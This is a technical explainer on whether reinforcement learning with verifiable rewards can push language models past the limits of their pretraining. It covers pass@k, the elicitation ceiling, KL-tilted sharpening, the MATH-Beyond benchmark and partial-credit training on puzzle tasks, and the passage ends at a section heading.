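# Can language models improve past the limits of their pretraining through reinforcement learning?

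## What self-improvement by reinforcement learning is, and what would limit it

Self-improvement by reinforcement learning means training an AI model on its own attempts. The model produces answers to problems, an automatic check scores them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now rely heavily on this method. Researchers disagree about whether repeating the cycle can take a model beyond what its earlier training on human text made possible, or can only make it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

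People often illustrate the two possibilities with AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, began with random moves and the rules of the game and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025), began as a network already trained on a vast amount of human writing, and reinforcement learning then strengthened its habit of working through a problem at length before answering. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, so its skill must have come from its own play. It is much harder to tell how much of DeepSeek-R1's skill came from reinforcement learning and how much was there already.

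### Language models, rewards and repeated attempts

Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over strings of text. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore spreads probability over many possible answers, a few of them likely and most extremely unlikely, so two runs on the same question can give a right answer and then a wrong one.

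Pretraining first makes the distribution useful. It adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) until the model gives high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by humans. The base model is the model that reinforcement learning starts from. It is usually freshly pretrained, but sometimes it has had further training, which makes some of the comparisons less clear.

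Reinforcement learning then changes the distribution using a reward. In the kind discussed here, the reward comes from a verifier, meaning whatever judges an answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setting, in which the verifier returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward over many problems and many sampled answers. The verifier doesn't grade the intermediate steps, and the model isn't shown a good solution.

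A language model samples each answer from a distribution, so a single attempt is a poor guide to what it can do. If each sampled answer is right with probability s, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is right is 1 − (1 − s)^k. When s is 1%, that chance is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 92% for 256. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is roughly what a user experiences, and researchers use pass@k at a large k to try to measure which problems the model can solve at all.

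A model can fail a problem when it always takes its most probable next token, yet solve it when sampled many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school word problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always took its most probable next token, and got right afterwards. The experiment drew 64 answers per problem from the base model. Its pass@k was 0.235 at one sample and 1.00 at 64, meaning that every problem had at least one correct answer among the 64. The problems are few and easy, so this is more an illustration than a result.

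Large k also makes lucky guesses more likely to count as successes. In mathematics the verifier usually checks only the final number, so a correct guess earns the same reward as a proof. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition and a popular benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. Among the hardest grade-school problems that their base model ever solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer reached by sound reasoning, as did 5 of 6 AIME problems. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing does not account for most of the problems that pass@k counts as solved at moderate k. Guessing is less of a problem in programming, because guesses hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

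### Once round the training loop

The training loop is one model's weights improving repeatedly through reinforcement learning on the model's own output. A Python exercise shows all of it.

In many systems, people write the tasks in advance. In more ambitious ones, the model writes a task as the proposer, then attempts it as the solver. For example, the proposer might write "Return the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one" and add three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [5, 5, 4] should give 4, and [7] should give None. The proposer in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) supplies test cases for its coding problems in much this way. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), the tests come from a separate verifier role, which the same model can also play.

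The solver then writes, say, eight programs. Five sort the list and return the second item from the end, which wrongly gives 5 for the list [5, 5, 4]. The other three remove duplicates first and return 4.

To verify the programs, Python runs all eight against the tests, and the three that pass every test get a reward of 1. This doesn't check whether the tests themselves are good. If the proposer had mistakenly written a test that expected 7 for the list [7], the correct programs would have scored 0.

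The weights are then updated, commonly with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). This rule takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average, here 3/8, and divides by the standard deviation, here about 0.48. Each passing program ends up with +1.29 and each failing one with −0.77. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the passing programs and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones, in proportion to these numbers. If all eight attempts had failed, every number would have been zero and the exercise would have contributed nothing, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The same is true of an exercise that all eight attempts solve.

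The next round starts with the changed model in both roles. All problems share the same weights, so training the model to remove duplicates in this exercise also slightly changes how it handles lists elsewhere. The model could go beyond the base model only through these wider changes, because it was already right on this exercise three times in eight.

A proposer also needs a reward for writing useful exercises. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets this reward to 1 minus the solver's success rate, or to zero if the solver always or never succeeds. The exercise above would get a reward of 0.625. The paper's tasks differ slightly from that exercise. Typically, the proposer writes a program and an input, Python computes the output, and the solver has to predict it without running the code.

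*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires a self-improving loop to run without people annotating or correcting as it goes, and each round to build on the results of earlier ones. The loop can use verifiers, critics and even teacher models, provided that they run automatically. This seems the right place to draw the line, since AlphaZero's self-play also relied on the rules of the game to determine who had won.

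### Four things a "limit" can mean

The claim that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond its pretraining may refer to any of four limits. One of them rules out almost nothing, and people on both sides of the argument fail to keep the other three separate.

**Strict support** is the set of answers to which a model gives any probability above zero. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, since e to any finite power is positive. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite answer the generation rules permit therefore has some chance of appearing. This includes sequences that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would never produce, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes. A correct proof of a famous conjecture, if a short enough one exists, therefore has positive probability under a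 mediocre model today, but it also has positive probability under random typing. If each token is drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, a particular 500-token text has a probability of 1 in 10^2500.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a formal result that if the base model cannot generate any correct answer, no algorithm of the usual family can make progress. Taken literally, this condition never holds for a softmax model, which gives every token a nonzero probability. The result applies in practice only if "cannot" means "will not, in any feasible number of samples". Many samplers do exclude unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, so the other tokens had no chance of being chosen. But that is a sampler setting, which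 is easy to change.

**Effective support** is the set of answers likely enough to turn up within a realistic number of samples, so it depends on how many samples are allowed. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 independent samples without a success, one can be 95% confident that the chance of success per sample is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700, but success may still be possible.

In their data on dice puzzles, whether the base model has the skill depends on how many attempts it gets. This base model was not purely pretrained, since it had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked answers. It solved none of the puzzles with four attempts at each, 54% with 2,048, and all of them with 8,192. After reinforcement learning, it solved 18% on the first attempt and all of them within 32. Cai and colleagues account for this dependence by grading problems for each model by how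 many samples the first success takes, from "easy" (one) through "frontier" (33 to 256) to "beyond" (no success in 256).

The serious version of the pessimistic claim, called the elicitation ceiling, is that reinforcement learning can only make reliable what is already in the base model's effective support, meaning what it could produce with enough sampling. People take this hypothesis seriously partly because of a finding in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). Fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's response brought its performance close to that of its reinforcement-trained counterpart. Two tokens can't convey much mathematics, so the base model must already have had the ability. A plausible mechanism for the ceiling is sharpening, in which training only moves probability towards answers that score well and that the model already gives some weight.

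**The information in the human text** is a different kind of limit. Practice at reasoning cannot reveal the result of an experiment that nobody wrote down, or a stranger's date of birth. But a theorem follows from axioms that appear many times in the text, just as good play at Go follows from the rules. The limit therefore restricts factual knowledge tightly but mathematics and programming very little, because the difficulty there is in finding the consequences of what the text already contains.

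Wu and colleagues tested factual knowledge with SimpleQA, a set of short questions with definite answers. Given 2,048 attempts at each of 433 questions, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 38.6% of them correctly at least once before reinforcement learning and 37.0% afterwards. For a 14-billion-parameter pair, with 1,024 attempts per question, the figures were 27.0% and 26.8%. With so many attempts, some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses. Still, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems did not add factual knowledge, which is unsurprising.

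**The level of human skill** is how well the people who produced the training data could do the task. It is easy to confuse with the information limit, but a chess experiment shows the difference. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a language-model-style network on transcripts of human games, without reinforcement learning. The network sometimes played better than every player in its data. They attribute this to sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most probable moves. Different players make different mistakes, so this tends to filter out the mistakes and leave the move that most players would favour. The network passed the level of human skill in its data but neither of the other two practical limits, because it had no information beyond the games and chose moves to which it already gave high probability.

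Human skill can also limit training. Yang and colleagues argue that once a model matches its supervisors, their feedback may no longer give it useful information. A Python interpreter or a proof checker does not have that problem, which is a large part of the appeal of checkable rewards.

A model can pass some of these limits without passing others. AlphaZero passed human skill and went far beyond the effective support of its starting point, since a network that moves at random will practically never produce a master-level game, but it used almost no information from human text. A model that reads this morning's newspaper gains information that was not in its pretraining text without becoming more skilful. A model could also stay entirely under the elicitation ceiling and still outdo people. If a base model finds, once in 5,000 tries, a proof that no mathematician has found, training it to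 produce the proof every time adds nothing to its effective support at a budget of 5,000 tries, but the trained model reliably does something no human has managed. An argument for the elicitation ceiling therefore does not by itself show that models will stay near human level, although people often use it that way.

### The training loop and the research loop

All of this concerns the training loop, in which the weights change while the architecture, the pretraining data and the update rule stay fixed. In the research loop, AI systems do the research that produces the next model, including its architecture, data and pretraining. DeepSeek's work illustrates the difference. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, reasoned well, but its writing was unreadable and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the team collected thousands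 of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, trained on those first, and then added several stages of reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning. No reward in the original loop would have led to that plan. People noticed the fault and redesigned the process, which is work that AI systems would do in a research loop.

Parts of the research loop already exist. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, and Anthropic estimates that its own model now leads about a quarter of its model research, under human supervision. The research loop and the training loop can have different limits. If the elicitation ceiling holds, it holds relative to a given base model, and a research loop can replace the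 base model. Doing so would still require better data or methods, and money for the pretraining. A training loop with no ceiling might produce a system that is excellent at solving checkable problems but of little help in deciding which experiment to run next. Worries about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds itself up because AI systems do the work of improving AI, mainly concern the research loop. The training loop matters to these worries chiefly because it could produce systems good enough to run the research loop.

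## Why training on reward may only sharpen what the base model can do

The argument for the elicitation ceiling starts with the algebra of how a reward changes the probability of an answer the model already gives some weight. If an answer has very little weight, the model will probably never sample it and so never be rewarded for it.

### How a reward changes a probability

Some training recipes penalise a model for drifting away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that the new model gives, it takes the logarithm of how much likelier that answer has become, and then averages over the answers. For a single problem x, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

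E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, E_π is the average over answers drawn from π, and β is the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. Up to a constant, extra probability on an answer is worth r(y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)), so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

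π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give the same formula. Training "tilts" the base model's distribution towards answers that score well.

With a pass/fail reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of every right answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones alone before rescaling. If the base model answers correctly with probability p, the ideal trained model does so with probability

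p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

If p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, then exp(1/β) is about 22,000, the numerator is about 22.0, the denominator is about 23.0, and the result is about 0.96. Training therefore raises the model's success rate on the problem from 0.1% to about 96%.

If an answer has probability zero, multiplying that probability by 22,000 still gives zero. But a softmax model gives every answer a probability above zero, so this fact, often cited as proof of the ceiling, excludes nothing by itself. The formula also keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two right answers fixed. If the base model is a hundred times more likely to write a clumsy correct proof than an elegant one, the trained model is too. The tilt never lowers the chance of success on any problem, which will matter for the experiments.

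Without a penalty, no single distribution is best, because any model that always answers correctly earns the full reward. Yue and colleagues dropped the penalty in the runs they trained themselves, so the ceiling in those runs has to come from sampling.

### Why a rare answer may never earn a reward

The formula describes where training would end up if the trainer could score every possible answer. In practice, it scores only the answers the model produces. Suppose a run makes eight attempts at a problem on each of 200 passes through the data, or 1,600 attempts.

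| Chance of success per attempt before training | Ideal chance after training (β = 0.1) | Chance that 1,600 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.16% |

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, 1,600 attempts will almost certainly all fail. It would need about 1.6 million attempts for an 80% chance of at least one success. When every attempt fails, a pass/fail reward gives no gradient towards the right answer. Some recipes score failures −1 instead of 0, which makes those particular failures less likely, but the probability they lose spreads over everything else the model might write, without singling out the right answer.

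Training quickly reinforces a success once one turns up. Under GRPO, a lone success among eight attempts gets a weight of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The right answer becomes more likely, so the next group of eight is more likely to contain it and reinforce it again. The model therefore tends either to learn a problem or to make no progress on it, depending largely on the number of attempts. This account treats each problem in isolation, but practice on other problems can also raise the chance of success on a given problem.

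### Sharpening with the model as its own judge

Huang and colleagues analyzed sharpening theoretically in a setting with no outside verifier. The model's reward is its own confidence, which in the main analysis is the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer. With this reward, the tilting formula raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already most likely.

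Training a model on its own scoring of its answers cannot add information, according to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It can still help, because scoring a finished answer can be much easier than finding the one that would score best. For example, a model might give the first token A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.4, where A leads to ten equally likely endings and B leads to only one. If the model always takes the likeliest next token, it starts with A and finishes with an answer of probability 0.06, although the answer starting with B has probability 0.4. In the worst case, finding the likeliest whole answer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently. Training can do that search in advance and store the result in the weights.

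The paper analyses two ways to do this. SFT-Sharpening samples N answers to each prompt and keeps the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. It then uses supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, to train on the answers it kept. RLHF-Sharpening uses reinforcement learning on the self-reward with a KL penalty, and needs only two answers per prompt in the first version the paper analyses.

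Both depend on coverage, which is how much probability the base model already gives to its best answer. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient, the average of 1/π_base(best answer) over prompts. If the best answer has probability 1/1,000 on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. SFT-Sharpening comes close to that minimum. Because the coefficient averages reciprocals, a few hard prompts can dominate it. If the best answer has probability one in a million on 1% of prompts, the coefficient is at least 10,000.

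Deliberate exploration can remove the need for coverage. Huang and colleagues analyse a version of RLHF-Sharpening with an exploration bonus, and the number of samples it needs depends on the complexity of the model family. In their example, an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features. The coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with d, but the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. This is possible because even a bad answer's score gives information about the weights, which determine the best answer.

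This is an exception to the idea that training can only find what ordinary sampling turns up, since the best answer may be far outside the base model's effective support. But the exception is narrow, because the method relies on a graded score and a simple structure shared by all answers, while a pass/fail verifier gives every failed proof the same zero. Huang and colleagues call the example "quite stylized". The method also still finds the answer that the base model ranks highest, so it won't help if that answer is wrong.

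The experiments use small models on school mathematics, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science. Choosing the most likely of 50 sampled answers beat plain sampling for every combination of model and task. Fine-tuning a small Microsoft model, Phi3.5-Mini, on answers chosen this way raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 19% relative to always taking the most likely next token, but by only 1.8% on grade-school problems. The experiments included fine-tuning only where selection had already looked promising, so these results probably overstate the typical gain. Choosing from more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, for example because short answers tend to have higher probability and leave less room for reasoning.

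### The pass@k crossover

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning raises the ceiling on what a model can solve. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if an outside verifier accepted any of k attempts. The tests covered six mathematics benchmarks, several programming benchmarks and geometry-style problems with images. The trained models did much better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME problems, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but ended up behind.

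A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. After training, the model solves one problem on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues list which of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME a 7-billion-parameter base model and its reward-trained version each solved at least once. The base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had missed and failed on four that its base model had solved.

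The crossover also became more pronounced during training. In one run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The trained model's answers had become more alike, so Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until they were as varied as the base model's. This improved pass@256 slightly, but it remained below the base model's.

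Yue and colleagues describe the crossover as universal, but the results in their detailed tables are less uniform. On MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, all six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared came out slightly ahead of the base model at pass@256, with GRPO at 97.2% against 96.2%. One algorithm, Reinforce++, was also ahead on the harder held-out set, by 0.6 points. These margins are about five problems each, so I wouldn't use them to argue that reinforcement learning expands what a model can do, but they suggest that how far a model falls behind its base model depends on the training recipe.

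The crossover also conflicts with the tilting formula. Under the ideal tilt, the chance of success rises on every problem, so the trained model should lead at every k, with the base model only catching up as k grows. A trained model that falls behind has lost some ability, presumably because all problems share the same weights and strengthening one approach weakens others. The crossover is therefore good evidence that ordinary training narrows a model, but weaker evidence for a ceiling. A better recipe might avoid the narrowing, and we still wouldn't know whether the model could learn anything new.

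Other groups have seen the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning, reports that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Wu and colleagues compared which individual problems models could solve before and after training, with up to thousands of attempts at each. After training, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 problems that its base model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Luck will account for some of these changes, on problems where the chance of success is tiny, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

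The larger models, with 14 billion parameters, lost very little. One could no longer solve 23 of the more than 2,400 problems its base model could solve, but it gained 8 new ones. So the narrowing may mostly affect small models or particular training recipes.

### Learning from a better model

Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with two versions of it, one trained by reinforcement learning and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on that stronger model's worked answers. The distilled model was well ahead of the base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. The network was therefore large enough to hold better skills, but reinforcement learning lacked examples of them.

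Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics data in two ways. With 256 attempts per problem, the model trained by supervised fine-tuning solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model solved more problems than the supervised model on the first attempt (40.8% versus 36.0%) but fewer within 256 attempts (55.2% versus 66.9%). From this experiment, I would choose the reinforcement learning model as a reliable assistant, but probably the supervised model as a starting point for further training.

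### Problems that a thousand attempts did not solve

Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting new abilities, because base models already solve nearly all their problems given enough attempts. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) instead collects problems that some models fail even after many attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with 53,682 competition-style problems, kept those with clean whole-number answers, and discarded any that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved within 16 attempts. They also required a much stronger model to reproduce the reference answer, so that a wrong answer key wouldn't pass for a hard problem. Then they gave 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. The benchmark consists of the 181 problems that at least one model failed on every attempt.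 All 11 base models failed 41 of these.

The problems are not especially hard for people. They cover ordinary high-school topics, and their median difficulty is 4 out of 10 by GPT-5's ratings.

The benchmark gives a trained model the problems that its base model failed and counts how many the trained model solves in 1,024 attempts. Three 1.5-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning solved 5%, 8% and 10% of 115 problems. The top two were earlier and later versions of the same model, which solved two more problems after the extra training. Skywork-OR1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a higher temperature and a control to keep its answers varied, solved 21% of 99 problems. Two Qwen3 models that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base models failed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the training set-ups differ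 too much to compare the models directly. They interpret the gap as a failure of exploration, meaning that the networks could learn the solutions but did not find them in their own attempts.

Even the low scores may overstate what reinforcement learning adds. A problem that the base model solves once in 2,000 attempts on average has a 60% chance of going unsolved in the filter's 1,024 attempts and entering the benchmark. The same model, with no further training, would then have a 40% chance of solving it in another 1,024 attempts. Some of the apparent expansion could therefore come from the extra attempts rather than the training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users to run the base model again before training, which would show how much.

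### Objections to pass@k as a measure of ability

Everything since the algebra has relied on pass@k at a large k, which several groups think is a bad measure. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k tends to 1 as k grows for any problem with a non-zero chance of success. On one set of probability exercises with only 30 possible answers, the base model reached 100% given 8,192 attempts, as blind guessing would.

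They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and that the weight shifts towards values of τ near zero as k grows. Pass@1024 therefore mostly reflects whether the success rate is above roughly one in a thousand. Averaged over five kinds of exercise that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 15% of problems on at least 20% of its attempts, and a GRPO-trained model solved 23%. When the threshold was 80% of attempts, the base model solved 1% and the GRPO-trained model 12%.

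These numbers should matter more than pass@1024 to anyone who wants to use the model. But people who think pretraining sets a ceiling already expect reinforcement learning to make a model more reliable, so they can accept all of these results. The objection is a reason not to call the base model "more capable", but it leaves open whether training can produce answers that the base model would never find.

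In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and sound reasoning. Another language model judges the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter trained model beat its base model for every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested the same pair by final answers alone and found that the base model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew.

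So the base model's late gains may come partly from lucky guesses. Hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest that guessing is not the main cause, but they covered only a few dozen problems. The automated judge covers far more answers but could be biased toward the tidier style of a trained model, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand.

Programming should be a clearer test, since guessing is hardly a problem there, but the results are mixed. Yue and colleagues found the crossover in programming too, while Wen and colleagues point to another group's model that kept its lead on recent programming problems, so the answer seems to vary between models. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also finds that the shape of the curves changes with the task, the size of the model and the sampling settings, and recommends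 reading pass@k with caution.

Researchers disagree on a safe value of k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32, on the grounds that more attempts mainly give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose 1,024 because a smaller budget would miss much of what the base model can do. Both choices are reasonable because they measure different things. A large k is the right choice for measuring the base model's ceiling, provided that the reasoning is checked.

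### One run is not a loop

These experiments mostly support the conclusion that a single run of current reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems makes small open models more reliable but lets them solve few problems they couldn't solve before. The measurements so far don't show that repeating the process could never add much.

The amount of training matters here. In the run that Yue and colleagues followed step by step, I estimate from the batch sizes that each training problem received about 230 attempts. They then tested the model with 256 attempts per problem. A problem that the base model fails to solve in 256 attempts would rarely have earned a reward during training, so the model could learn to solve such problems only through skills carried over from others. The result still shows that little carried over, but a longer run or a different choice of problems might have a different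 outcome.

Yue and colleagues limit their claim to "current" methods and leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model. They suggest that the results differ from those in Go because the space of possible texts is so vast that training needs a pretrained model to find any rewards at all, and that same model then keeps the search close to what it already does. They expect better exploration to help, along with tasks in which the model acts over several turns and gets feedback.

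Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested the suggestion about several turns in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, including questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion, but I'm not convinced. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. On mathematics problems that were not part of its training, it gained three and lost three, so a few changes either way are normal. The paper's analysis of the mechanism also finds that training shifted the model towards strategies it already had, which sounds a lot like sharpening.

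Repeating the training on the same problems would not change the argument much. Two rounds of tilting at β = 0.1 multiply the odds of a right answer by 22,000 twice, exactly as one round at β = 0.05 would, and there is still nothing to reward on a problem the model never solves. Changing the problems from round to round could make a difference. Suppose that practice on easier problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from one in a million to one in a thousand. In the next round, 1,600 attempts would have an 80% chance of finding a solution instead of a 0.16% chance, and training could then make that solution more likely. The ceiling argument doesn't rule this out, and none of these experiments ran enough rounds to test it.

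## How training reaches solutions the starting model never samples

Training can teach a model to solve a hard problem without ever rewarding an answer to that problem, because the same weights handle every problem. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps, and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It then gets all five right with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000 attempts, so a run of 1,600 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of producing a correct solution.

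Suppose a model practises each step of a five-step problem separately, starting with a one-in-ten chance of success on each. At that rate, 57% of groups of eight attempts at a step contain at least one success, so training has plenty to reinforce. If practice raises the success rate on each step to 0.9, the model solves the full problem with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. Smaller gains can also be enough for ordinary reinforcement on the full problem to take over, since 1,600 attempts at it have a 40% chance of including a success at 0.2 per step and a 98% chance at 0.3.

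The tilting formula still describes each round, but each round starts from a different model. So an answer outside the base model's effective support can be well inside that of the model that starts round three.

The arithmetic depends on three assumptions. The model must be able to practise the steps separately, with a verifier for each. It must perform a step as well within a longer solution as it did when practising that step alone. It must also select the right steps and combine them in sequence. Recent experiments provide evidence on all three assumptions, and the last two often fail.

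### Partial credit

With partial credit, a program's reward is the share of tests it passes, so a program that fails only a few tests scores higher than one that fails them all. Eight failed attempts can then get eight different scores, and GRPO can push the model towards the better attempts.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit to train a model on problems that it had never solved. Their benchmark, DELTA, consists of programming problems that software generates from templates, so that each family of problems calls for one kind of solution. They adapted part of it from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players design factories that accept or reject robots according to the sequence of colours on a tape each robot carries. Solutions to the original game survived only as images on old websites. They invented a text language for describing the factories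 and wrote new puzzles for it, so neither could have appeared in a model's pretraining data. The language has two working parts. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and a painter adds a colour at the back. The prompt explains these rules, so the model only has to learn how to use them.

In the HAS puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The base model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 already trained to follow instructions, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. If that figure covers the 100 test puzzles, the model failed all 12,800 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000.

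Plain GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress because no attempt ever earned a reward. Partial credit helped for about 100 steps, but progress then levelled off with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test. One reason may be that partial credit also rewards programs that are wrong in a systematic way. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct. Sun and colleagues then switched the partly trained model back to the pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved essentially every puzzle in the family, including the ones it had not trained on.

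Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term first used for networks that memorise a small training set and much later suddenly learn the general rule. A simpler explanation may be enough, because the puzzles in a family share a strategy and each success makes the next more likely across the whole family. Each training step included 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, there is a success about once every 13 steps. At one in 100, there are seven or eight per step. The flat stretch lasted about 345,000 attempts, or roughly 470 per training puzzle, and stopping the run at step 400 would have seemed to show a ceiling.

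The recipe doesn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria problems, partial credit rose modestly and then stalled, and the model never produced a program that passed every test. Partial credit helps only if training can get from programs that pass some tests to one that passes them all, which isn't guaranteed.

Sun and colleagues also tested how well a trained skill generalizes, using programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon and return its position at a given moment. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,000 basic problems from six families, such as rotating containers, gravity and several balls at once. The base model solved a few of these problems, so a pass/fail reward was enough. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. On harder versions, the trained model solved 50–75% of easy variations, 15–50% of medium ones and under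 10% of hard ones. On problems that combined two families, such as a moving container with gravity, it succeeded 60–70% of the time, up from almost never before training.

The model's score stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution. In these problems, a ball starts in a special position that makes it repeat the same path forever, and a good program has to exploit that regularity. The model could merge two pieces of simulation code but could not notice an unfamiliar regularity.

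### Easier tasks first, and replayed successes

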